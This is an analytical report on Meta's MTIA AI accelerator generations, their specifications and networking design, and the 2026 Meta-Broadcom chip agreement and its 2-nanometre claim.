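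Li's statement indicates that Meta had not given up on training chips altogether. It is consistent with the report in The Information, whose sources had said that Meta was replacing its most advanced training chip with a simpler one. Meta could cancel Olympus, start Phoebe and truthfully say that it still planned to train models on its own chips. Li's words, "we expect and are hopeful", also express an ambition more than a firm schedule.

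Hock Tan was more emphatic on Broadcom's earnings call the same day. "The MTIA roadmap is alive and well," he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom’s AI chip business jumps 106%* (2026). He added that MTIA was shipping and that Meta was aiming for "multiple gigawatts" in 2027 and beyond. He was responding to "recent analyst reports", according to Molla's *Meta doubles down on custom inference chips after reportedly scrapping training chip*.

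Tan's reply was a good answer to those analysts, because a programme that is delivering chips has not stopped. Meta's own statement that MTIA 300 was in production also supports him. The reply is weaker on the question of delay, because Meta had been installing older MTIA chips since 2024 and "shipping" could describe those too. The figure for 2027 was a very large target, since even two gigawatts would be nearly eighty times the power that 300,000 of the second-generation chips would draw.

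Tan also had reasons to be optimistic in public. Broadcom had just forecast more than $100 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2027, Meta was one of its main customers for them, and Tan was still a Meta director. The reply did not settle anything about Olympus, because Broadcom's roadmap with Meta could be healthy without a chip that relied on Rivos technology.

A week later Meta announced four new MTIA generations for deployment by the end of 2027, as Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026) reported. According to Zuhair's comparison of the four, only MTIA 300 is designed mainly for training, and it trains recommendation models.

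## March 2026: four new chips planned by the end of 2027

Of the four chips that Meta announced on 11 March 2026, MTIA 300 was already in production, and MTIA 400 had finished its laboratory tests and was on its way into data centres. MTIA 450 and MTIA 500 were planned for 2027. XPU.pub's independent analysis, *Meta Bares MTIA Roadmap, Accelerates NPU Development* (2026), therefore counted three new designs rather than four.

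The chips also have different purposes. MTIA 300 trains recommendation models, and Meta describes MTIA 400 as a general chip. MTIA 450 and 500 are mainly for generative AI inference, which means running models that write text or make images. Zuhair reproduced the specifications that Meta published, and the deployment dates come from Meta:

| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
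| Main purpose | Recommendation training | General | Generative AI inference | Generative AI inference |
| Status or plan in March 2026 | In production | Tested, deployment next | Early 2027 | 2027 |
| Power rating | 800 watts | 1,200 watts | 1,400 watts | 1,700 watts |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB | 384–512 GB |
| HBM speed, per second | 6.1 TB | 9.2 TB | 18.4 TB | 27.6 TB |
| 16-bit operations per second | 0.6 quadrillion | 3 quadrillion | 3.5 quadrillion | 5 quadrillion |
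| 8-bit (MX8) operations per second | 1.2 quadrillion | 6 quadrillion | 7 quadrillion | 10 quadrillion |
| 4-bit (MX4) operations per second | none | 12 quadrillion | 21 quadrillion | 30 quadrillion |
| Chips in a scale-up group | 16 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Scale-up link per chip, per second | 1 TB | 1.2 TB | 1.2 TB | 1.2 TB |
| Scale-out link per chip, per second | 200 GB | 100 GB | 100 GB | 100 GB |

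MTIA 500's power rating is about nineteen times that of MTIA 200, according to figures in SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts internally developed AI chips for inference workloads* (2026).

Meta's engineers described MTIA 300 and 400 in more detail at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. According to ServeTheHome's *Meta’s MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), they gave MTIA 400's memory speed as 9.4 terabytes a second, 2% more than the March figure of 9.2. They also said its memory was 46 times as fast as MTIA 200's, which fits 9.4 better than 9.2.

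### The processing elements of MTIA 300

MTIA 300 is the first of Meta's chips to use chiplets. One compute chiplet does the arithmetic, two network chiplets connect the chip to others, and stacks of HBM sit alongside. The compute chiplet uses a 3-nanometre process and the network chiplets an older 5-nanometre one, according to ServeTheHome. (The claim of a 2-nanometre MTIA chip came in April, in the announcement with Broadcom.)

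The compute chiplet has 72 working processing elements in a 12-by-6 grid, plus spares so that a chiplet with a small manufacturing defect can still be used.

Each element works much as it did in MTIA 200. It has a data-movement unit, a dot product engine for multiplying matrices, a reduction engine for adding up the results, and a special function unit for simple steps such as setting negative numbers to zero.

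The two processor cores that control these units also handle calculations that none of the units can do. Both cores in MTIA 300 can work on a whole row of numbers at once, while only one could in MTIA 200, according to Maddury and Kansal.

The elements have also become faster. Maddury and Kansal reported 2.77 trillion 16-bit operations a second for one element of MTIA 200. Dividing MTIA 300's total by its 72 elements gives about 8.3 trillion per element.

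### How the message engines handle communication

The bottleneck in training recommendation models is the exchange of embedding rows between accelerators. For every batch of examples, each accelerator sends a different set of rows to every other one, which engineers call an all-to-all exchange. The exchange is large because embedding tables can contain more than 99% of a model's parameters, according to Meta.

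The accelerators also have to combine their results. Each one works on different examples and calculates its own corrections to the shared parameters. An operation called AllReduce adds up these corrections and sends the total to every accelerator.

One common method arranges the accelerators in a ring. With four accelerators, each divides its corrections into four parts and sends one part to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. After three such steps, each accelerator has the complete sum for one part. The accelerators then pass the finished sums around the ring in three more steps.

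Meta reported that GPUs can lose more than 20% of their arithmetic speed while they run these exchanges. MTIA 300 avoids nearly all of this loss by handing the exchanges to its sixteen message engines. Bland, Antunes and colleagues (2026), in *HCCL*, described the procedure:

1. The server's CPU writes out the whole exchange in advance as a list of small instructions, and notes which ones have to wait for others.
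2. A control core on the chip checks that the data is ready and divides the list among the message engines.
3. In each engine, a small processor core works through its share of the list. It passes instructions to send or receive data to a network controller.
4. When two sets of numbers need adding, the engine's "near-memory compute" unit reads both, adds them and writes the result back. The processing elements take no part.

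Together the sixteen near-memory units can process 2.8 terabytes a second, more than twice what the network can deliver, so adding doesn't slow the traffic. The units can only add and copy, which is enough for AllReduce.

### The network chiplets

Each network chiplet contains six network controllers, each carrying 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second. In a typical GPU server, the network card is separate, and data reaches it over the server's internal PCIe connection. On MTIA 300, the controllers are in the same package as the arithmetic units and read the chip's memory directly.

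Meta also reduced the time it takes to start a transfer. Normally a processor writes an instruction into memory and then alerts the network controller with a signal called a doorbell. The controller has to fetch the instruction before it can fetch the data. On MTIA 300, the message engine writes the instruction straight into the controller, which saves about 800 billionths of a second per transfer. This requires the controller to store all waiting instructions in its own small memory, but Bland and colleagues found that Meta's models stay well within that limit.

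Meta can connect any of the twelve controllers to either the scale-up or the scale-out network. It initially assigned eight to scale-up and two to scale-out, and left two unused, according to Bland and colleagues. That gives 800 gigabytes a second within the rack and 200 between racks. The 1 terabyte a second that Meta lists for scale-up would also require the two unused controllers.

### What Meta measured on MTIA 300

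Bland and colleagues measured exchanges at up to 940 gigabytes a second within a single rack of 16 accelerators, where the ten active controllers have a theoretical maximum of 1,000. Larger groups depend more on the slower links between racks, but software can sometimes reduce that traffic. When every accelerator has to receive the same data, for example, the software can send less of it between racks and spread it over the fast links inside each rack. An exchange of this kind reached 838 gigabytes a second across 128 accelerators in eight racks, although each accelerator's links to other racks carry only 200 gigabytes a second.

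An all-to-all exchange gains much less from this, because every message is different. With two racks, half the data has to leave the rack where it starts.

Meta's engineers compared MTIA 300 with Nvidia's older H100 GPUs on the same kinds of exchange. MTIA 300 was notably faster with 16 or more accelerators, or with messages larger than 16 megabytes. Bland and colleagues attribute this to MTIA 300's larger scale-up group and to scale-up links that are 2.2 times as fast. The H100 tended to be faster for small messages. In two real training jobs they examined, most of the messages were medium-sized or large, so this weakness matters little for the work MTIA 300 was built to do. It would matter more for generating text with language models, which involves many small messages.

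Meta's largest reported advantage is in training a recommendation model with 150 billion parameters. An equivalent GPU cluster spent 3.9 times as long on communication as 40 MTIA 300 accelerators did. Training as a whole speeds up by less, because communication is only part of the work. If communication took 40% of the GPU cluster's time (an assumed figure) and everything else ran at the same speed, training would be about 1.4 times as fast on MTIA 300.

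The Hot Chips talk included results for training as a whole. MTIA 300 reached parity with GPUs at a competitive total cost of ownership, according to ServeTheHome, and was more than 1.8 times as fast in both the forward and backward passes. The model makes its predictions in the forward pass, and the computer uses the errors to work out how to change each parameter in the backward pass. Meta credited the fast memory and cache, and the specialised units.

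These two results are hard to reconcile. If both passes ran 1.8 times as fast and nothing else slowed down, MTIA 300 should have done better than parity. The speed-up may apply only to certain models or parts of the calculation, and "parity" may refer to the overall result for all of Meta's models. ServeTheHome's report, which its reporter wrote live during the talk, doesn't name the GPU or the models. The GPU may have been the H100, since Bland and colleagues say Meta's other paper on MTIA 300 used an H100. Parity with an H100 would be useful to Meta if MTIA 300 is cheaper, but it wouldn't show that MTIA 300 can match the Nvidia GPUs Meta was ordering in 2026.

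Parity is still a strong result for a first training chip. MTIA 300 performs 0.6 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, about a quarter of the B200's speed, because Meta chose to devote more of the chip to memory and networking. Its 216 gigabytes of memory also help reduce traffic, since each accelerator can process more examples at a time and a job therefore needs fewer accelerators. Each MTIA 300 also has its own CPU, which can take over some of the parameter updates.

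### MTIA 400 and the 72-chip rack

MTIA 400 is a much larger chip with a broader purpose. Its package contains five chiplets, according to Heise's *Meta's AI accelerators to overtake Nvidia & Co. in 2027*. Two compute chiplets sit in the middle and also contain the memory controllers. Two others handle the network, and the fifth connects the chip to the server and coordinates the rest. Heise counted four HBM stacks, but Meta said at Hot Chips that there were eight.

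Each compute chiplet has 48 working elements in an eight-by-six grid, plus a spare row. The two chiplets together have 96 elements, a third more than MTIA 300, but perform five times as many operations a second. Each element does about 31 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 8.3 trillion in MTIA 300. ServeTheHome reported that Meta had packed the multiplying circuits more densely.

Meta kept several features for recommendation models. The chip has two kinds of cache for embeddings, one of which keeps the most frequently used rows close to the accelerator when a table is too large for it. The special function unit can also collect 64 scattered numbers in one clock cycle, which helps when a model has to look up rows all over a table.

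MTIA 400 is also the first of these chips to calculate in MX4. It supports two versions of MX8, one of which is meant for training and shares a scale factor across each block of 16 by 16 numbers. Square blocks suit training because it uses the same matrix in both its original and transposed forms, and a square block keeps the same scale factor in both.

Each tray holds four MTIA 400s, and eighteen trays form a scale-up group of 72 chips. A backplane with switches lets each chip reach any other at up to 1.2 terabytes a second. The group has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, six times as much as the 16 chips in an MTIA 300 group. The weights of a language model with a trillion parameters would take up about 1 terabyte at 8 bits per parameter, leaving most of the memory for users' conversations.

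Meta gave each MTIA 400 half the scale-out speed of MTIA 300 because so much traffic can stay within the larger group. Scale-out traffic now leaves through the server's PCIe switch instead of the network chiplets.

The 72 accelerators alone may draw 86 kilowatts. Meta cools them with liquid, but many of its older data centres lack the pipes for this. The standard rack therefore comes with additional racks that cool the liquid with air, so Meta can install the system in those buildings without waiting for new plumbing.

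Meta calls MTIA 400 "competitive with leading commercial products" but does not name them. The Tom's Hardware article *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference* took this to mean Nvidia's H100 and H200, while XPU.pub compared the chip with the newer Blackwell generation. On paper, MTIA 400's memory is 15% faster than that of the B200, a Blackwell GPU, and its 16-bit arithmetic is a third faster.

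MTIA 400 needs much more power to do this, though. It is rated at 1,200 watts, while Meta runs its B200s at 750. MTIA 400 can read about 7.7 gigabytes a second from memory per watt, compared with about 10.7 for the B200. This comparison is rough, because a B200 may not reach its peak speed at 750 watts and neither power figure includes the rest of the server. ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips talk gives only peak speeds for MTIA 400, with no results on real models, so the claim that it is competitive rests on specifications for now.

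### Why Meta put inference first

Meta designed MTIA 450 and 500 for generative AI inference first, reversing the usual order of priorities. It accepts that they may be less suitable for training, though it says they can do that too. The announcement came soon after news reports that Meta had cancelled Olympus, its most advanced training chip, so "inference first" also described what remained in the plan. But Meta is very unlikely to have chosen the policy because of the cancellation, since it must have settled most of MTIA 450's design before the cancellation to deploy the chip in early 2027.

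A simple calculation shows what Meta hopes to gain. Suppose a language model has to read 50 gigabytes of parameters for each token it writes. At 9.2 terabytes a second, an MTIA 400 needs 5.4 milliseconds to read them:

9,200 gigabytes per second ÷ 50 gigabytes per token = 184 tokens per second

This is the most that a single user could get from one chip. At the memory speed Meta gave at Hot Chips, 9.4 terabytes a second, the limit would be 188 tokens a second. The limit depends only on memory speed, so it would be 368 on MTIA 450 and 552 on MTIA 500. If the parameters take one byte each, MTIA 400 does the arithmetic for a token in less than 0.02 milliseconds.

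With 100 users in one batch, MTIA 400 could still give each one 184 tokens a second, or 18,400 in total, because the 1.7 milliseconds of arithmetic per step would fit within the 5.4 milliseconds spent reading from memory. Above about 326 users, the arithmetic would take longer than the reading, so faster memory would no longer help. MTIA 450 would then be only 17% faster than MTIA 400 in MX8, or 75% faster in MX4.

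However, the chip also has to read each conversation's key-value cache. If each of the 100 users has a cache of 1.3 gigabytes, which is what Llama 3 70B needs for about 4,000 tokens, the chip has to read 180 gigabytes per step instead of 50. Each user then gets at most 51 tokens a second on MTIA 400 and 102 on MTIA 450, so doubling the memory speed once again doubles the output, even with a large batch. Meta's case for putting memory first is therefore stronger for long conversations than for large batches of short requests.

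The example also assumes that the model runs on one chip. If eight MTIA 400s each held an eighth of the parameters, they could read them all in 0.7 milliseconds, which would allow almost 1,500 tokens a second for one user. But the chips would also have to combine their results, and a model with 80 layers that does this twice per layer needs 160 exchanges for each token. Bland and colleagues got small exchanges on MTIA 300 to take just under 6 millionths of a second each. At that rate, the exchanges would add almost 1 millisecond per token, more than the time spent reading parameters, and the speed would fall to about 600 tokens a second.

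This is why Meta's engineers worked on small messages even though MTIA 300 mainly trains recommendation models. Their fastest method skips part of the message engines' usual procedure by having the processing elements send instructions directly to the network controllers. The message engines only track which messages have arrived.

A second improvement helps with mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few specialised parts of the model, called experts. A token's destination is not set until the model has chosen the experts, and normally the server would begin to prepare the exchange only then. Bland and colleagues instead have the message engines load the exchange early and wait for a signal from the processing elements. In one test the exchange took 123 millionths of a second but held up the calculation for only 31 of them.

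A mixture-of-experts model might have 500 gigabytes of parameters, of which the chip reads only 50 for one token. Batching saves less here than in the earlier 50-gigabyte example, because different users' tokens often need different experts, so the chip has to read more of the model.

Meta's specifications show the change in priorities. MTIA 300 can do 98 operations at 16-bit precision for each byte it reads from HBM. The ratio rises to 326 on MTIA 400, compared with about 280 for the B200, then falls to 190 on MTIA 450 and 181 on MTIA 500. MTIA 400 therefore resembles a general-purpose GPU in this respect, while its successors have much more memory bandwidth relative to their computing power.

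### What changes in MTIA 450 and 500

MTIA 450 has the same amount of memory as MTIA 400 but can read it twice as fast. Heise inferred that Meta would switch to a newer generation of memory, possibly HBM4. That is plausible because, if MTIA 450 also has eight stacks, each one has to deliver 2.3 terabytes a second, about twice as much as the HBM3E stacks in MTIA 400.

MTIA 450 also has new circuits to relieve a bottleneck in attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token matters for the next one. Attention first multiplies matrices to get a score for every earlier token, then uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into proportions that add up to one. Softmax needs exponentials, which the matrix units cannot calculate, so very fast matrix units may have to wait for softmax to finish.

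Meta increased the MX4 speed by 75% and the MX8 speed by 17%. It wants MX4 mainly for the experts in mixture-of-experts models, which contain most of the models' parameters. The chip can also combine numbers in different low-precision formats without first converting them in software. Meta says it has added its own number formats that preserve model quality and take up little space on the chip, but it has not published the formats or test results for them.

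In MTIA 500, Meta replaces the two large compute chiplets with four smaller ones, arranged two by two. HBM stacks surround them, along with two network chiplets and a chiplet that connects to the server's CPU and the scale-out network. Smaller chiplets generally waste less silicon, because a defect spoils only the chiplet it falls on. They also need more connections, and data takes longer to move between chiplets than within one. Meta presents the arrangement as a further step in its modular approach and has not said how large these effects are.

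MTIA 500 has 50% higher memory speed, 43% higher MX4 speed and up to 80% more memory than MTIA 450. Meta gave a capacity range of 384 to 512 gigabytes, which suggests it had not yet chosen the memory stacks. The size of the scale-up group may also change. In March Meta listed groups of 72 chips for MTIA 500, but ServeTheHome reported from Hot Chips that the chip would focus more on scaling, in line with an industry trend towards groups of more than 72.

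### The 25-fold increase in arithmetic

Meta advertised a 25-fold rise in arithmetic speed from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500, and news reports such as The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs* described this as a jump in computing power. The comparison uses two number formats, as Meta notes in brackets. MTIA 300's figure is 1.2 quadrillion operations a second in MX8, and MTIA 500's is 30 quadrillion in MX4.

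From MTIA 300 to MTIA 500, MX8 speed rises 8.3-fold, from 1.2 to 10 quadrillion operations per second. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic rises by the same factor, from 0.6 to 5 quadrillion. The remaining factor of three comes from using 4-bit numbers, which MTIA 500 processes three times as fast as 8-bit ones. MTIA 300 cannot calculate in MX4, so MX4 speed can be compared only from MTIA 400 onward. It rises 2.5-fold from MTIA 400 to MTIA 500.

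The 25-fold figure is fair only for a model that works well in MX4 and would otherwise have run on MTIA 300 in MX8. Few models meet both conditions, because MTIA 300 is for recommendation models and Meta added MX4 for language models.

Most of the 8.3-fold increase comes from MTIA 400, which is five times as fast as MTIA 300 in MX8. MTIA 450 is 17% faster than MTIA 400, and MTIA 500 is 43% faster than MTIA 450. The newer chips also draw more power, so MTIA 500 does only 3.9 times as many MX8 operations per watt of rated power as MTIA 300.

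Meta's other headline figure, a 4.5-fold increase in memory speed, uses the same measure for each chip. Memory speed per watt rises 2.1-fold, and all of that gain comes from MTIA 450 and 500, since MTIA 400 reads no more data per watt than MTIA 300. The later two chips are therefore the more important part of the plan for a company short of electricity.

### How Meta plans to release a chip every six months

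Chip companies usually launch a new AI chip every one to two years. Meta says it can release one "every six months or less". A shorter interval reduces the risk that AI models will have changed by the time a chip arrives, and it lets Meta adopt new memory types and manufacturing processes sooner.

Meta changes only part of the system with each new chip. It puts the network controllers and the server connection on separate chiplets from the arithmetic units, so it can reuse them when the arithmetic units change. MTIA 400, 450 and 500 also share a chassis, rack and network, so Meta can test these once and put each new chip into a rack that technicians already know how to install. Meta lists only these three chips as sharing this hardware, and MTIA 300 has a smaller scale-up group, although Heise wrote that all four would run in the same servers.

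Reuse is limited because every planned generation changes the compute chiplet, the most complex part. MTIA 400 adds MX4 and uses a different grid, MTIA 450 adds the circuits for attention, and MTIA 500 divides the arithmetic among smaller pieces. Each generation therefore needs at least one new tape-out, with its cost and risk of failure. The shared rack also has to supply more power and cooling over time, because 72 MTIA 500s may draw 122 kilowatts, 42% more than 72 MTIA 400s.

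Meta plans to release a chip every six months, but a chip usually takes two years or more from the start of design to deployment, according to XPU.pub. If each MTIA generation took that long, Meta would need about four designs in progress at any time. Reusing chiplets should shorten the work on each, and Meta says it can make some improvements in months rather than years. But engineers still have to begin one chip before they know how its predecessor performs in production. A mistake in a shared part, such as a network chiplet, could affect several generations.

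Meta's record gives only limited support for the schedule. It announced MTIA 200 in April 2024. Nearly two years later, it reported that MTIA 300 was in production. XPU.pub's analyst, who had been sceptical of MTIA until then, wrote that MTIA's limited deployment had made it look like a "vanity project", although Meta had reported hundreds of thousands of chips in use. The analyst thought Meta would join the leading makers of custom accelerators if it carried out the plan.

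The plan could also change. SemiAnalysis reported in July that Meta's hardware plans shifted so often that an engineer's current project might be pointless six months later. That report mainly concerned staff who had come from Rivos, and it did not say that Meta had dropped any of the four chips announced in March. In September, The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026) still gave 2027 as the deployment year for the MTIA chips code-named Arke and Astrid.

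## 14 April 2026: what Meta and Broadcom agreed

Meta and Broadcom announced their agreement about five weeks after Meta published its plan for four new chips. Each company issued its own statement, but the contract is private. Both companies described a commitment of more than 1 gigawatt with a larger rollout to follow. The year 2029 and the description of the new chip as the "industry's first 2nm AI compute accelerator" appear only in Broadcom's statement.

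### What is committed and what is planned

The firmest wording in Meta's statement is "a commitment that exceeds 1GW", which Meta called "the first phase of a sustained, multi-gigawatt rollout". The statement doesn't make clear what each company must do. Bloomberg Government described a commitment to develop chips that would provide the capacity, while TechSpot wrote that Meta had committed to deploying it. Broadcom could fulfil a promise to develop chips by delivering a working design, but Meta would have to buy hardware to fulfil a promise to deploy a gigawatt. The second reading is more natural, since a design alone doesn't draw power. AMD was much clearer in February, when it told the US securities regulator which part of Meta's order was binding.

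Everything beyond the first phase is a plan. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke of "multiple gigawatts over time", and Tan expected growth "over the next few years". Tan had been more specific in March, when he told analysts that Meta was aiming for multiple gigawatts in 2027 and beyond. The April agreement may contain such a target, but the companies did not publish one.

The 2029 end date is also less firm than the headlines suggested. Broadcom wrote only that the partnership came "with plans to extend through 2029". That would fit a shorter contract that both sides expect to renew, or a general agreement under which Meta orders each chip generation separately. The Next Web's *Meta and Broadcom extend their AI chip deal to 2029* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Meta with custom silicon through 2029* both treated 2029 as part of the deal.

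It is also unclear how many new chips the deal adds. Meta promised to develop "multiple generations" with Broadcom, but that could refer to the four chips it had announced in March, which it mentioned in the same statement. The schedule for those four runs only to the end of 2027. If Meta kept releasing a chip every six months, it would release about four more by the end of 2029, but neither company named any.

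Some of the figures in news reports did not come from the companies. Tom's Hardware wrote that the deal included hundreds of thousands of processors, but that the companies would not give exact volumes. That number is plausible for a gigawatt of hardware. Bloomberg Government cited an unnamed person for its estimate that the rollout would be worth billions of dollars.

### Who does what on the chip

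Broadcom's XPU platform provides ready-made parts and engineering services that a customer uses to build its own accelerator. The parts include circuits for connecting to HBM, PCIe and Ethernet, as well as complete chiplets and optical components, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom unveils gigantic 3.5D XDSiP platform for AI XPUs*. This lets the customer concentrate on the processing units.

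This is a sensible way to divide the work. Connection circuits are hard to design because signals weaken and distort once they leave the silicon, but every accelerator needs them, so Meta would gain little from having its own version. Meta's knowledge of its models is much more useful for deciding how the processing units should work.

MTIA 400 suggests how Meta and Broadcom divide the design work. Meta's engineers have described the chip's processing elements and message engines in detail, so Meta probably designed them. The chip also connects to eight stacks of HBM, an Ethernet network and the server's CPU. Broadcom sells finished circuits for all of these connections, but the companies have not published a list of which ones Meta uses.

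MTIA's small processor cores, which schedule the work of the chip's other units, are modified versions of designs from another supplier, Andes Technology, according to Tom's Hardware. These cores use RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, but the units that do most of the arithmetic do not.

In a typical project, the customer writes a detailed description of the chip's logic, and Broadcom's engineers turn it into a physical layout, which sets the position of billions of transistors and the wires between them. TSMC manufactures the silicon from that layout. The chiplets and HBM then go into a package, and Broadcom tests the finished chips and delivers them. MTIA probably follows this pattern. SemiAnalysis wrote that buying Rivos had given Meta the means to manage manufacturing and testing without a partner such as Broadcom, which implies that Broadcom had been managing both.

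Besides design help, Broadcom gives Meta access to its existing share of TSMC's scarce packaging capacity. Meta would have had to compete for its own share if it had dealt with TSMC directly.

Meta also listed "advanced packaging" among Broadcom's tasks, without naming a method. Broadcom's newest method is 3.5D XDSiP. It combines 3D packaging, which stacks chiplets, with 2.5D packaging, which places the stacks beside the HBM on an interposer (Broadcom, 2026). The chiplets are joined face to face, with their wired surfaces touching, so signals travel a very short distance and don't have to pass through the thickness of the silicon. Broadcom's lead product of this type has four compute chiplets, one chiplet for connections and six HBM modules, according to Tom's Hardware.

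Broadcom expected to ship accelerators with this packaging to more customers from the second half of 2026, but Meta may not be one of them yet. The MTIA 400 package that ServeTheHome described has its compute chiplets side by side, which needs only 2.5D packaging. Meta's description of MTIA 500 doesn't mention stacking.

### From one chip to a cluster

The agreement covers much of the equipment that connects the accelerators. Converge Digest listed Ethernet switches, PCIe connections, optical links and high-speed serial links, all of which Broadcom makes.

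The serial links are part of the chip. Inside a chip, data travels along thousands of parallel wires, but its package has room for far fewer connections to the outside. A circuit called a SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser) takes the bits from many slow wires and sends them one after another down a single fast one. Another SerDes at the far end puts them back onto parallel wires.

MTIA 400 can send 1.2 terabytes, or 9,600 gigabits, a second to the other chips in its group. At 100 gigabits a second per lane, this would take 96 outgoing lanes:

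9,600 gigabits per second ÷ 100 gigabits per second per lane = 96 lanes

It would take 48 lanes at 200 gigabits per second or 24 at 400. Faster lanes leave more of the chip's edge for memory connections and reduce the number of cables in the rack.

SerDes technology can therefore determine who wins an order. TrendForce's *MediaTek Advances 400G SerDes on 2nm* (2026) relayed a report that MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer that competes with Broadcom, expected to have a 400-gigabit SerDes ready in the second half of 2027. Industry sources thought this would help it bid for Meta's future AI chips. With a 336-gigabit version, MediaTek had already won a large share of the orders for a coming generation of Google's TPU.

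A PCIe switch lets the accelerators, CPU and network cards in a server exchange data, and an accelerator can send data straight to a network card without first copying it into the CPU's memory. MTIA 400 uses this route for traffic that leaves its 72-chip group. Its PCIe Gen6 connection carries about 128 gigabytes a second in each direction if it has the usual 16 lanes. The chip's scale-out speed of 100 gigabytes a second fits within that but would leave little capacity for other traffic.

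Ethernet switches do the rest, and Tom's Hardware reported that Broadcom would supply them for three distances:

- Scale-up switches work within a group of accelerators. They have to pass on each message with very little delay. Nvidia uses its own technology, NVLink, for this job, but MTIA 400 uses Ethernet here as well.
- Scale-out switches work between groups in one data centre. Their main difficulty is congestion, since thousands of accelerators may send data at the same moment and a single late message can hold up a training job.
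- "Scale-across" switches connect data centres at different sites, so that a company can use several buildings for one job when no single site has enough electricity.

Distance makes the last of these much harder. Light takes about 5 millionths of a second to travel a kilometre in optical fibre, so a round trip to a site 100 kilometres away takes 1 millisecond. At 100 gigabytes a second, another 100 megabytes will arrive at an overloaded switch before a warning to the sender can stop the flow. The switch needs enough memory to hold that data, or it will lose some of it. For this reason, Broadcom sells separate families of switch chips, Tomahawk for traffic inside a data centre and Jericho for long links between data centres.

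Optical parts turn electrical signals into light and back. At these speeds a copper cable works over only a few metres, which is enough inside a rack but not between distant racks. Tom's Hardware expected Broadcom to eventually supply Meta with optical links for scale-up too, since both companies belong to an industry group drafting a common standard for them. Optical links would help Meta if it wants groups of more than 72 accelerators, because copper cables may not reach across a larger group.

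Meta will buy Ethernet equipment from Nvidia as well as Broadcom, because it agreed in February to adopt Nvidia's competing Spectrum-X. The companies did not publish how much equipment Meta will buy under either agreement.

### The claim of the first 2-nanometre AI accelerator

News reports repeated Broadcom's claim in different forms. TechSpot wrote that the chips would be the first AI silicon on a 2-nanometre process. The Next Web called them the first "custom" AI chips to use one, a narrower claim that excludes general-purpose GPUs. Broadcom's own phrase, "AI compute accelerator", would also cover a GPU from AMD or Nvidia.

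Broadcom's claim cannot refer to MTIA 300, whose compute chiplet uses a 3-nanometre process. Meta has not published the process for the other three chips. MTIA 400 is unlikely, since Meta had finished testing it by March and gave no sign that it used a newer process. The likelier candidates are MTIA 450 and MTIA 500, both due in 2027.

Reports from Taiwan point to MTIA 450, but they link the chip to MediaTek rather than Broadcom. Liu and Chen, in *MediaTek reportedly wins Meta's new 2nm ASIC order*, described an order for a 2-nanometre chip with mass production in the first half of 2027. Wccftech, citing the same outlet's reporting, said the chip was code-named Arke and intended for inference. In September 2026 The News International linked the name Arke to MTIA 450. The date and the purpose both match Meta's plan to deploy MTIA 450 for inference in early 2027.

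According to these reports, MediaTek is designing Arke, but Meta names Broadcom as its partner for the whole MTIA family. The first report may have been wrong. Liu and Chen themselves wrote that MediaTek and Broadcom were still competing for Meta's new projects. Meta may also have moved the work to Broadcom later, given each company a different part of it, or reused the code name for another chip. MTIA 450 is the best guess for the 2-nanometre chip, but the guess is based on a chain of code names in second-hand reports.

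Whichever chip Broadcom meant, AMD almost certainly shipped a 2-nanometre accelerator first. The compute chiplets in AMD's MI455X use TSMC's 2-nanometre process (Rißka, *AMD Instinct MI455X vorgestellt*). Lisa Su said in November that AMD had begun shipping this GPU in volume in the third quarter of 2026 (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). MTIA 450 is not due in large numbers until months later. Su also named Meta among the first customers to switch on racks of the new GPU, so Meta was using AMD's 2-nanometre accelerators before it planned to deploy its own.

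Meta's Iris chip does not change this. *Meta readies Iris chip, locks in supply for push to 14 gigawatts* (Wang, 2026) reports that Meta planned to begin manufacturing it only in September 2026, and an advanced chip takes months to manufacture and package. Iris would have arrived after AMD's first volume shipments even if it used a 2-nanometre process, which is doubtful because its original schedule had it in mass production by the end of 2025.

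Broadcom could have meant that its design was the first to be ready, rather than the first to reach customers, but outsiders cannot check that. The narrower version of the claim in The Next Web could still turn out to be true, since the MI455X is not a custom chip made for one customer.

Broadcom had good reason to be confident about the 2-nanometre process, because it had delivered a 2-nanometre design to a customer before it announced the agreement with Meta. In February it had begun shipping what it called the industry's first 2-nanometre "custom compute SoC", made for the Japanese company Fujitsu. (An SoC, or system on a chip, combines several functions that once needed separate chips.) That product is for Fujitsu's MONAKA, a general processor for AI and scientific computing, so it doesn't count as an earlier AI accelerator.

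The process matters less to Meta than the attention it received suggests. A newer process lets designers fit more circuits into the same area or use less power for the same work, which helps when electricity is scarce. But MTIA 450's biggest improvement for language models is its doubled memory speed, which depends mostly on the HBM. Meta also mixes processes within a chip, so probably only part of the chip will use the new one. AMD's MI455X likewise uses the new process for some chiplets and a 3-nanometre process for the others.

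Converge Digest reported that the first deployment would include the 2-nanometre chip, though Broadcom's wording was less direct. If the report is right and the chip is MTIA 450, much of the first gigawatt cannot be deployed before 2027.

### What the companies did not publish

Neither statement gives a price, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether MTIA costs less than the GPUs it replaces. Lower cost is Meta's main reason for making the chip. Even if the total price were known, the comparison would also depend on who pays for the design work and the tape-outs, and on who bears the cost if HBM prices keep rising. If Broadcom had agreed to a fixed price and its own costs then went up, it would gain much less from the deal.

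The companies have not published a delivery schedule. A gigawatt would be a major addition to Meta's computing power if it arrived by the end of 2027, but would matter far less if it were spread over the years to 2029. A schedule would also need to distinguish between chips that Broadcom has shipped and chips that Meta has switched on. Discussing Broadcom's cautious forecast on an analyst call in September, Tan said the company could ship "significantly more" but had to consider whether customers would deploy the chips on time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). He was talking about Broadcom's customers in general, and a shortage of finished data centres could delay any of them.

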